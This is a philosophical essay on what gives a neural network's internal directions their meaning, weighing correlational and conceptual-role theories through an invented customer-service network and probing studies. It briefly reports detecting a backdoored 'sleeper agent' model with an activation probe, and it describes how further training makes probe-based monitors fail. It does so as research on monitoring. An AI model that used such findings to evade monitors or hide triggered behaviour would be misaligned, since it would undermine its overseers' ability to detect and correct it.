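# What fixes the meaning of a neural network's internal representation: correlation, causal role or training history

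## Hidden directions, probes and the question of what fixes their content

An artificial neural network turns one set of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, producing many intermediate numbers along the way. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, often report that some pattern among these intermediate numbers represents something, such as that a sentence is true or that a film review is favourable. Developers build monitors on such findings, and some proposals would go further and use an AI's own concepts to reward it. But it is not obvious what makes a claim about representation correct. It could be that the pattern correlates with the truth of sentences, that the network uses the pattern to produce its answers, or that training shaped the pattern for some job. Often all three are true and nobody has to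 choose between them, but further training that acts on the pattern can leave some of these true and others false.

### Activations, weights and training

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives the usual sizes as several thousand numbers per list and from 30 or fewer layers to 80 or more. An activation lasts only as long as the computation that produces it, unlike the model's weights, which are the numbers that govern the arithmetic and stay the same from one input to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) are referring to activations when they ask, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, whether language models represent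 the world.

Training sets the network's weights. Engineers choose a loss, a quantity that is high when the network does badly. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. In pretraining, the loss measures how poorly the network predicts the next token of existing text. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the text is the opening of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own", and training makes "way" a more probable continuation. Fine-tuning is further training towards a narrower goal, often with a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed.

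An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a fixed line through that space, and an activation's position along it is a single number, found by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results. In three dimensions, for example, the activation (2, −1, 4) has the position 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since some concepts have a curved or otherwise more complicated shape.

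The usual way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations alone. The researcher collects labelled examples, records the activations, and fits a direction and a cut-off that separate the labels. A readout is the number that a probe, or any other fixed formula, gives for an activation. A simpler method is to average the activations for each of two classes and subtract one average from the other. Barez and colleagues describe its use on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when its input contained a hidden trigger. The direction came from simple examples, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and no. The readout picked out the triggered inputs with a score above 99%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The experimenters attributed this to triggered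 and ordinary inputs lying so far apart in the activation space that many directions would have separated them. A readout can therefore be very accurate and still leave open what, if anything, the direction means.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the coastline it depicts is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this distinction to neural networks. The vehicle is an internal state, such as an activation's position along a direction. The content is what that state is about, and it determines what would make the state correct or incorrect.

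The word "feature", a favourite in interpretability research, blurs the distinction between a network's states and the contents they represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, collects examples from two well-known interpretability papers that use the word in both senses. In one sentence features are parts of the network connected by weights, and in another they are the whiskers of a cat or the shiny front of a car. Separating the two senses lets a researcher ask which contents a network represents, and separately which of its states carry them.

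Neither inquiry explains why a given vehicle has the content it has. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This is a sensible standard for laboratory work, where researchers can look for the correlation and then change the activation directly to see whether the output changes. But because the definition requires both, a structure that stops predicting the concept no longer counts as a feature for it, even if it still affects the output as before. The definition leaves open whether that structure has lost its content or has kept it and become unreliable.

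### Two uses of the word "representation"

In machine-learning papers, "representation" often just means an activation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) place this usage at the most permissive of three levels, where any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second level also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. The third requires the system to actually use the state. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they think the most permissive one works well for much of the mathematical study of networks.

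Philosophers mostly use a narrower notion, on which a representation is a state that can be correct or incorrect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this in terms of truth conditions, meaning that the state would be true if the world were one way and false if it were another. The permissive usage leaves no room for this, as an example from Baker and colleagues shows. Someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes, then reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so those states would not count as mistaken if information were the only test.

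Misrepresentation is also different from having no content at all. "All birds fly" is false, but "All blergs floop", another of Baker and colleagues' examples, is nonsense, so it can't even be false. An internal state might fail in either way. A direction that is often wrong about customers is still about customers, so somebody could try to correct its errors, which they couldn't do if it had stopped being about anything.

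### The customer network

Suppose a company trains a network on its customer-service chats to predict the next message from the chat so far. Activations in one middle layer usually have a high value along a certain direction when the customer is satisfied and a low value when the customer is dissatisfied. Half of all customers are satisfied, and the direction classifies 90% of chats correctly. If the errors are split evenly between the two groups, then in 1,000 chats the value is high for 450 of the 500 satisfied customers and 50 of the 500 dissatisfied ones. Later layers use this value to predict the next message, with a high value making a message of thanks more probable and a low value making a demand for a refund more probable.

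The network is invented but plausible. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain why pretraining should produce such directions. A frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, so tracking the customer's mood helps the network predict the text. The closest precedent is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network solely to predict the next character in about 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. (A single unit is a direction that runs along one entry of the list.) With a simple cut-off, that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When Radford and colleagues held the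 unit at its positive setting, the network wrote reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative setting it wrote complaints about wasted time and money.

Later work found the same thing in transformers, the design behind current language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods, including a linear probe, to look for a sentiment direction, and the methods largely agreed. Removing the activations' component along that direction reduced one model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%, so later computation clearly depended on it.

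A study of emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives readers reason to be careful about the customer example. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that changing activations along these directions changed the model's behaviour. But the directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, and did not by themselves keep a steady record of how any particular person felt. A real counterpart of the customer direction might likewise represent the tone of the next few words, or politeness, and still match customer satisfaction nine times in ten. The example therefore specifies how the direction behaves but does not establish that it means "satisfied".

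Now the engineers, who want more satisfied customers, fine-tune the network with a reward for a high readout along this direction. The formula for the readout stays the same, but the weights change, and the readout may rise for reasons that have little to do with customer satisfaction.

### Three questions about the network after the reward

Some weeks later a manager asks whether the satisfaction direction "still works". This could mean at least three things. The first is whether the direction still means "satisfied", which is a question about the content of one vehicle, the same line in the same layer. The second is whether the network still has the concept of a satisfied customer anywhere, which concerns every vehicle in the network. The third is whether the readout is still accurate, which anyone with a batch of chats and the customers' honest ratings can check by comparing the formula's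 output with those ratings.

Experiments on real networks show that a probe's accuracy can badly misrepresent what information a network contains. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training. A simple remapping from the new activations to the old ones, which needed no labels, restored the probes' normal performance in all nine cases. The information was still present, but training had changed where it was encoded, so the old probes no longer detected it.

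A probe can also lose accuracy when the model's weights have not changed. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines prompt tuning and prefix tuning, which adapt a model by training extra vectors to feed in alongside the prompt. A probe that scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the original activations scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted ones, and retraining it brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.80. Padding of the same length disrupted the original probe in a similar way, so a fall in a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the concept has changed.

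Training can also actually remove content from the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a different training set-up that pushed activations to resemble what a probe could reconstruct from them. This removed whatever the probe could not recover, so no new probe will find it there.

A network may also keep a concept while changing which component represents it. Barez and colleagues review studies of networks over the course of training, in which the components that carry out a procedure change while the procedure itself persists. The customer network could start using a different direction to distinguish satisfied customers from angry ones, leaving the old one unused. Or the old direction could acquire a new function. Baker and colleagues point to a region of the human brain that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and that, in people who can read, carries information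 about written words. Nobody would count its response to a word as an error in detecting faces.

Measurement alone cannot show whether a direction has become less accurate or changed its meaning. Suppose the readout's agreement with the truth drops from 90% to 60%. The direction may still mean "satisfied" and now be wrong about four customers in ten. Or it may have come to mean something else, such as "this chat will earn a high reward", and be right about that nearly every time. Both descriptions fit the same hits and misses. Finding satisfaction elsewhere in the activations with a new probe would not settle whether the direction's meaning had changed, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, a network can carry leftover information that no later step uses. Choosing between the descriptions requires an account of what gives a representation its content, and the three main candidates are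 correlation, causal role and training history.

On the correlational account, a high position along the direction means "satisfied" if it carries the information that the customer is satisfied.

According to conceptual-role semantics, a hidden direction means "satisfied" if it plays that concept's role among the network's inputs, other internal states and outputs.

According to teleosemantics, the direction means "satisfied" if training selected it, or the later layers that use it, for a function that depends on the direction matching the customer's satisfaction.

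## Correlation with the world as what fixes content

The correlational account is the closest of the three to laboratory practice, because anyone who trains a probe is looking for a correlation. Its classic statement is *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a 1981 book by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who summarised it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). Dretske wanted to explain how a physical thing such as a brain can have thoughts about the world, without first assuming a mind that interprets anything. He built his explanation on information, which on his view exists whether or not anybody reads it. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about the animals in a wood even if nobody sees them.

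### Dretske's definition of information

According to Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal, and would be lower without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The link must also be lawful and not a coincidence. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading would have been different if that room had been colder, but not if the other had been.

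Dretske had reasons for requiring certainty, which is a high standard. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, information could disappear along a chain in which no single link had lost it. For example, B could be 0.91 likely given C, and A 0.91 likely given B, while A was less than 0.9 likely given C. Dretske also connected information with knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. He answered the worry that nothing is ever certain by saying that talk of information always takes some things as fixed. People who read voltmeters ignore the possibility that the spring might break, and Dretske calls such background assumptions "channel conditions".

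The satisfaction direction in the customer network fails this test. Given a high value, the probability that the customer is satisfied is only 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 can't be attributed to a malfunction such as a broken spring. Many philosophers think the test is at fault. *Probability and Information* gives the example of someone who asks a friend in the property business about houses for sale in South Palo Alto. The friend's answer is partial and only probable, but both of them still regard it as information. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some later theorists require only that a state raise the probability of what it carries information about. A high value along the satisfaction direction easily meets this requirement, since it raises the probability that the customer is satisfied from 0.5 to 0.9.

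### Mutual information

Once information comes in degrees, it needs a measure. Communication theory, the mathematics that engineers use to design telephone lines and codes, measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a property Z with possible values z, the entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). The throw of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The mutual information between Z and a state h is the amount by which learning h reduces the uncertainty about Z, on average:

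I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

In the customer network, let Z be whether the customer is satisfied, and let h be whether the value along the direction is high or low. Half of the customers are satisfied, so H(Z) is 1 bit. After a high value the chances are 0.9 satisfied and 0.1 dissatisfied, and after a low value they are the other way round. The uncertainty that remains is the same in both cases:

H(Z|h) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

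I(Z;h) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

A direction that is right nine times in ten therefore removes a little over half of the uncertainty about the customer.

This number measures how much information the activation carries, but not what that information is. A direction that was high for 90% of dissatisfied customers and low for 90% of satisfied ones would also score 0.531 bits, but anyone who thought the two directions had contents would give them opposite contents. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the customer's mood carries as much information about the activation as the activation carries about the mood, yet nobody thinks the mood represents the activation. Jerry Fodor made the same point in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) with the example of a barometer and the weather, which each carry information about the other.

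Dretske accepted this limit, so he built the theory on individual signals instead of averages. One message might report that a grandmother has had a stroke and another that a daughter is getting married. An engineer can average the number of bits in the two messages, but not their contents. In *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Isaac (2018) disputes the usual view that communication theory can't help explain content. But the content Isaac finds in it is what philosophers call natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire, and natural meaning is usually thought to be incapable of being false.

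### What a successful probe shows

A probe that does well on new examples is good evidence of mutual information. Its only input is the activation, so if its readout carries 0.531 bits about satisfaction, the activation must carry at least that much. A weak probe may still miss information that a better one would find.

Success in predicting satisfaction from an activation shows nothing further about the network. Computing an activation from a chat can lose information about the customer but cannot add any, so the raw text carries at least as much information about satisfaction as any layer does. If the amount of information determined what represents satisfaction, the best representation would be the raw text.

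Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have held only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and computed the board from those moves just as accurately. Ruling this out requires intervening on the activations, which provides a different kind of evidence.

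Larger networks also allow more chance correlations between activations and a target property, according to a proof by Gröger and colleagues discussed in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026). Earlier work had reported that the internal geometry of different models becomes more similar as they grow, but much of that similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for this effect. Testing a probe on fresh data protects against chance correlations, but the correlational account faces harder problems even when the correlation is real.

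### Too much information

Smoke carries information about fire, but Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) observe in *What does it mean to represent?* that it does not represent fire in any meaningful sense. If carrying information were enough to have content, nearly every effect in nature would have content about its causes.

Each signal would also have far too many contents. A sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing usually also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, yet a person can believe the first without believing the second. Cohen's *Information and Content* explains that Dretske's book dealt with this by limiting a signal's content to the information that is not nested in anything else the signal carries. One piece of information is nested in another if the second carries the first, as "this is a rectangle" is nested in "this is a square".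 This works for squares and rectangles, but Cohen points out that it fails for properties that must occur together. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. Each piece of information is nested in the other, so by Dretske's rule neither can be the content of any signal.

Misrepresentation is a harder problem for the account than nesting, which only concerns which true thing a signal means. A representation has to be able to get things wrong, but by Dretske's definition a signal can carry the information that a customer is satisfied only if the customer is satisfied. Dretske held that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

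### The disjunction problem

Fodor argued that correlation gives no grounds for treating a state's usual cause as its content and its unusual causes as errors. To see why, suppose that the 50 dissatisfied customers in 1,000 whose chats produce a high value are the polite ones, who write "thank you so much for looking into this" before complaining. All the other dissatisfied customers are rude.

1. A state's content is whatever reliably causes it.
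2. Satisfied customers reliably cause a high value.
3. Polite but dissatisfied customers also reliably cause a high value.
4. So a high value means "satisfied or polite".
5. A polite but dissatisfied customer is satisfied or polite, so when such a customer causes a high value, the network has made no mistake.

Fodor called the content in the fourth step a disjunction (an "or" statement), and the difficulty is known as the disjunction problem. The same steps would make any other error count as correct, by adding its cause to the list of things the state means.

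A stricter or more precise measure makes the problem worse. Given a high value, the probability of "satisfied" is 0.9 and the probability of "satisfied or polite" is 1, so only the disjunction meets Dretske's definition. Whether the value is high or low carries 0.531 bits of information about whether the customer is satisfied, 0.052 bits about whether the customer is a polite complainer, and 0.758 bits about whether the customer is one or the other. Choosing the property with the best correlation therefore means choosing the disjunction.

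The disjunction problem doesn't depend on "satisfied" being the correct content. Perhaps the direction only detects warm wording. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya take this view of a network that classifies faces by age. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", they hold that it has made no mistake from its own point of view, because it was detecting wrinkles and the wrinkles were there. That may well be the right description of many directions. But on the correlational account, no direction in any network could misrepresent anything, including the ones for which error is the natural description.

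Dretske's answer in his book was to count only part of a signal's history. While a child learns the concept of a bird, a teacher supplies good examples and corrects mistakes, so that a state in the child's head comes to respond to birds. The content is fixed once the learning ends, so if the child later says "bird" on seeing an aeroplane, the state misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, but this is less of a problem for a network, whose weights usually stop changing on a known date. His main objection was that an aeroplane flying past during the lessons would have set off the same state, so the lessons linked the state to anything that is a bird or an aeroplane. For the customer network, such cases actually occurred, since the training chats included polite complaints from the start.

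A defender could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child about the aeroplane. Fodor thought this reply abandoned the theory, because the teacher's intentions would then fix the content instead of correlation. A loss function has no intentions, but appealing to it doesn't help Dretske much here either. The customer network's loss penalised bad predictions of the next message, so it did not penalise a high value for a dissatisfied customer if the prediction was good.

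Another suggestion is that a state's content is whatever causes it in good conditions. Cohen replies that which conditions count as good depends on the content. Looking through a microscope is a good way to check a room for a paramecium but a bad way to check it for an aardvark. Similarly, someone who set aside polite complaints as "unclear chats" would already have decided that the direction was meant to detect satisfaction.

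### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, tries to pick out the right cause without mentioning good conditions or teachers. Forged banknotes pass in shops only because real ones do. If shops stopped taking real notes, the forgeries would be useless too, but if the forgeries stopped working, real notes would carry on as before. Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct uses in the same one-way fashion, and called this asymmetric dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out the conditions, which for the customer network come to this. A high value means "satisfied" if:

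- it is a law that satisfied customers cause high values;
- anything else that causes high values does so only because satisfied customers do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier, even though salivation does not mean "food". If the conditions hold, a high value caused by a polite complaint is an error, since polite complaints can cause high values only because satisfied customers do.

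The main objection is that the theory may assume the meaning it should explain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a brain state means "dog", and a fox in poor light sometimes causes it. The theory requires that a fox can cause that state only because dogs can. It is unclear why this should be so, since the state is a chemical event in some neurons and many things might set it off directly. The obvious explanation is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this explains the dependence by appealing to the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

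Neural networks face this objection because a researcher can raise the value along any direction by editing the activation, and the edit would work just as well if satisfied customers had no effect on the direction. The second condition therefore fails for every direction in every network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for brains stimulated by electrodes. Fodor's defenders could count only the causes that arrive through the ordinary input, but the dependence may well be the reverse of what they need. Suppose that phrases such as "thank you so much" raise the value. If satisfied customers all became curt, they would stop causing high values, but "thank you so much" would still cause them. Satisfied customers cause high values only because of how they write, so by Fodor's test the direction means the wording.

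Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, adds that the theory brings back the special conditions that Fodor set out to avoid. For errors to depend on satisfied customers but not the reverse, there must be some possible situation in which only satisfied customers cause high values. Philosophers have not agreed on any other way to separate the causes that fix content from the rest. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan doubts that any theory based on information or function yields contents as precise as those people ascribe to thoughts.

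### The distance problem

The trouble with wording is one case of a general difficulty in determining which of a state's causes, near or distant, it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object rather than the light coming from it or the pattern on the retina. If people represented only the light or the pattern, they would not try to sit on the chair. But the viewer's brain state correlates with the chair, the light and the retinal pattern. Landau and Keren raise the same question about neural networks, whose states also lie at the end of a long causal path.

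A language model's activations are connected to the world through people. Something is the case, a writer forms a belief about it and puts that belief into words, and the words determine the activation. Suppose the activation along some direction is usually high for true sentences and low for false ones, but is also high for "The colour red enrages bulls", which is false but widely believed and often printed. The direction might represent truth, in which case it misrepresents this sentence. It might instead represent what writers believe, or the sort of sentence people often write, and in either case the high activation would be correct.

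Researchers can collect sentences on which these properties differ and see which one the direction tracks best. Such tests are worth doing, but they always favor the text, because it is the last step before the network. Information about the world can be lost, but not gained, as it passes through beliefs and words. In the customer network, the text determines whether the value is high or low, so the two share a full bit, while the value and the customer's satisfaction share 0.531 bits. If a direction represented whatever it correlated with most strongly, every direction in every language model would represent text.

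Dretske argues, on the other side, that inputs with no physical property in common can all produce the same result in a mind, and that sometimes we can describe what unites them only by the information they carry. "It arrived early and the kids adore it" and "five stars, no complaints" share no words, and the simplest explanation of why both produce a high value is that both come from satisfied customers. This is a good reason to look past individual words, but it doesn't show that the value represents the customer's state of mind, because "the writer expresses satisfaction" unites the examples equally well.

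Fodor's reply to the distance problem also relied on variety. In passages that Boghossian quotes, Fodor argues that almost any glimpse or sound can make somebody think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs, so there is no complete list of nearby stimuli for the thought to be about instead. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, challenge his reasons for thinking the theory escapes the problem. The reply is weaker for a language model with fixed weights than for people. The model's vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed, so there is a complete list of the texts that produce a high value, though it is far too long to write down.

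None of this proves that a network trained on text can represent only text. Cohen reports an example from Barry Loewer, in which a child learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. It seems quite possible that the word means the animal and not the pictures, even though every lesson carried information about pictures. If so, something other than the correlations during learning makes the word refer to the animal.

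### How common the property is

Correlation also depends on the population. Suppose the company improves its service, so that 90% of its customers are satisfied instead of 50%. The weights are unchanged, and a satisfied customer still produces a high value 90% of the time and a dissatisfied one 10% of the time. The figures in the table follow from those two rates.

| Share of customers satisfied | Accuracy of the direction | Chance that a customer with a low value is dissatisfied | Mutual information |
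|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 0.211 bits |
| 99% | 90% | 8% | 0.025 bits |

When 90% of customers are satisfied, a low value is equally likely to come from a satisfied or a dissatisfied customer, since 90 of the 900 satisfied customers and 90 of the 100 dissatisfied ones produce it. Mutual information has fallen by more than half, though accuracy is unchanged. If every customer were satisfied, mutual information would be zero, because there would be no uncertainty to remove. Yet more punctual deliveries seem an odd reason to conclude that the direction had gradually lost its meaning.

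One remedy is to tie content to the rates themselves, which don't depend on how common satisfied customers are. Robert Rupert's best test theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, does this for natural kinds such as animal species. It holds that a mental term means the kind whose members trigger it most efficiently. A kind that triggers the term on three encounters out of three beats one that triggers it on four out of six, even though the second has triggered it more times. Satisfied customers are not a natural kind, so the theory does not apply to them. Applying its rule anyway would give the awkward result that a high value means a polite complainer, because polite complainers produce a high value every time and satisfied customers do so only 90% of the time.

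The rates can also shift while the weights stay the same. Suppose the company introduces a complaints form with no room for pleasantries. The polite complainers now write like the other dissatisfied customers, and none of them produces a high value. Given a high value, the probability that the customer is satisfied rises from 0.9 to 1. If the form counts as one of Dretske's channel conditions, the direction now carries the information that the customer is satisfied, which it did not carry before. A defender of the correlational account could avoid this by counting only one population, such as the customers in the original training chats. Dretske conceded that there is something arbitrary or pragmatic in deciding what to hold fixed. But the activations correlate equally well with one thing in the old chats and another in the new ones, so the reason for preferring the old chats would have to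 come from something other than correlation, such as their role in training the network.

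## Causal role inside the network as what fixes content

In conceptual-role semantics, a state's content depends on what the state causes as well as on the causes it correlates with. The idea grew out of Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of meaning as use. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, credits its revival among philosophers to Gilbert Harman, who followed Wilfrid Sellars, and to Hartry Field. Block defines an expression's conceptual role as the part it plays in reasoning and deliberation and, more generally, in getting a person from sensory input to behaviour. The expression can be a spoken word or, if the brain has its own code for thought, a brain state.

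Only some of an expression's causes and effects belong to its role. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, excludes any benefit of happy thoughts to a person's immune system, but includes what a thought would have caused in other circumstances. He compares this with the culinary role of herring, which covers everything about herring that matters to human dining but not the possibility that they amuse penguins.

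### "And" and "cat"

The theory suits the word "and" well, because nothing in the world is an "and" for the word to correlate with. To mean "and" by the word, it seems to be enough to infer both "it is cold" and "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", and to infer "it is cold and wet" from the other two together. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this to symbols inside a machine. A symbol AND means conjunction only if it yields TRUE when it joins TRUE with TRUE, and FALSE in the other three cases.

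Block's own example is an inner symbol that means "if" because of its effects, which include more than logical inferences. Suppose a brain contains the sentence IF FELIX IS A CAT, FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. When the brain also contains FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. When it contains FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to add FELIX IS NOT A CAT. When the question comes up whether Felix is an animal, it tends to start searching for FELIX IS A CAT.

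The role of a word like "cat" is harder to specify. Suppose that a word's role includes only inferences that hold by definition, such as the inference from "cat" to "animal". Then "cat" and "dog" have the same role, since "probably purrs" isn't part of the definition of a cat. Adding that a cat is not a dog doesn't help, because a dog is not a cat either. This shows that a person has two different words, but not which of them corresponds to another person's "cat". Suppose instead that the role includes every inference. Then two people who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous mean different things by "tiger", and each new belief changes some meanings, a consequence known as holism. Block would rather ask how similar two meanings are, along many dimensions, than whether they are the same, but he admits that he has no definite proposal for comparing roles.

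As Block reports it, Field held that two sentences have the same role if they are equally probable given any other sentence. This distinguishes "Felix is a cat" from "Felix is a dog", because learning that Felix purrs makes the first more probable and the second less so. But nobody could reason this way in full. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require about a billion conditional probabilities, roughly the number of ways in which thirty sentences can each be true or false. A language model is closer to Field's ideal than a person is, since it computes the probability of any next token given any text. However, Field's measure compares whole sentences, while a claim about a hidden direction concerns the computation that produces the probabilities.

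### The role of a hidden direction

A direction's causal role in a network consists of which inputs raise an activation's value along it, which later activations that value changes, and which outputs it alters. In the customer network, messages like "works perfectly" raise the value. A high value changes activations in later layers and so shifts the prediction from refund demands towards thanks. It might do this by lowering the value along another direction that is high when the customer wants to return something.

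Because the role includes what would happen in other circumstances, a researcher has to intervene to discover it, not just watch the network run. For example, they could raise the value along the direction during an angry customer's chat and check whether the later states and the predicted message become those of a satisfied customer. This is more informative than removing the direction's contribution, which shows only that something later depends on it.

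Fixing content by causal role avoids some of the problems with correlation. If the company's service improves, the mutual information falls, but the direction's role stays the same because the weights that determine it don't change. Information that no later step uses also gets no content, because it has no effects.

The polite complainers' high values also look more like errors now. The later layers respond to a high value by predicting thanks, but a polite complainer is about to ask for a refund. The network therefore treats these customers as satisfied and predicts less accurately as a result. This gives some reason to think the direction means "satisfied" rather than "satisfied or polite".

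This argument assumes that the response to polite complaints is a departure from the role rather than part of it. Block asks more generally whether a conceptual role consists of how people actually reason or how they ideally would. Actual reasoning includes common fallacies, such as the gambler's belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, while an ideal role requires something to determine the ideal. Block leaves the question open. If the network's actual behaviour fixes the role, polite complaints are just another input that raises the value, and there is again no error. The objection that the response makes the network's predictions worse relies on a standard of accuracy that comes from its training, not from its current causes and effects.

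### Piantadosi and Hill on where to find meaning

Piantadosi and Hill were replying to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two English speakers exchanging messages. It learns which signals tend to follow which, well enough to impersonate one of the speakers. But if asked to pick out a coconut, it would not know what to look for. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

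According to Piantadosi and Hill, this assumes that meaning comes from reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for. But people understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine could exist. They also understand "postage stamp" without having in mind everything it might apply to. A country could make its stamps out of glass, and intelligent ants might use a scent. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. The concept depends on other concepts and changes with them. Once people could pay by credit card, they knew straight away that they could buy stamps with one.

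If meaning is conceptual role, and conceptual role consists of relations among internal states, then we can't infer a network's meanings from its architecture, training data or objective, because two networks could share any of these while their internal states relate to each other differently. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that a model's random initial weights also influence it, and that theories based purely on external causes have trouble accounting for this.

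The argument counts against two common inferences: that a network has no concepts because it was trained only to predict text, and that it has a concept of satisfaction because its training data described many satisfied customers. Either conclusion requires examining the network's internal workings.

But Piantadosi and Hill go too far when they write that it would be impossible to conclude anything about a system's meanings from its data or architecture. A network trained only on lists of Othello moves surely has no concept of a refund. Their own explanation of how a model could learn conceptual roles also relies on the data. People's concepts shaped the text, so the text contains clues to those concepts, much as measurements of the moon's movement contain clues to gravity. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that data and objective are evidence about a network's conceptual roles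 but don't constitute them. Advocates of teleosemantics would reject even this claim.

Much of their evidence also concerns how activations are arranged, not what effects they have. They cite Abdou and colleagues, who found that in models trained on text, words for similar colours produce nearby activations. Two activations can be close together even if no later layer responds to the closeness. To establish a causal role, researchers have to find out what the network does with the arrangement.

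### When inputs and outputs come apart

Researchers often describe directions by their inputs alone. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. For each direction, they collect the texts that produce the highest values and label it with a language model's description of what those texts have in common.

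Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared such labels with two kinds based on output. For the first, they multiplied the direction by the weights that turn the network's last activation into a score for each token, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For the second, they raised the direction's value by hand and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. A language model then turned each list into a description. The study covered thousands of directions and single units in four models.

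Each description was then tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should produce a high value if the description was right and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average. In the output test, a judge model saw three sets of texts, one generated while the experimenters raised the value along the described direction and two generated while they raised it along other, randomly chosen directions. The description passed if the judge matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

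Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining them worked best on both tests. One direction had high values mainly on sentences about business and competition, but raising it made the model write about war. Together, these two findings suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

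Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 directions for which both had passed their tests. The two usually fit together. They were similar for 41 directions. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The researchers found no clear relation for the remaining 13.

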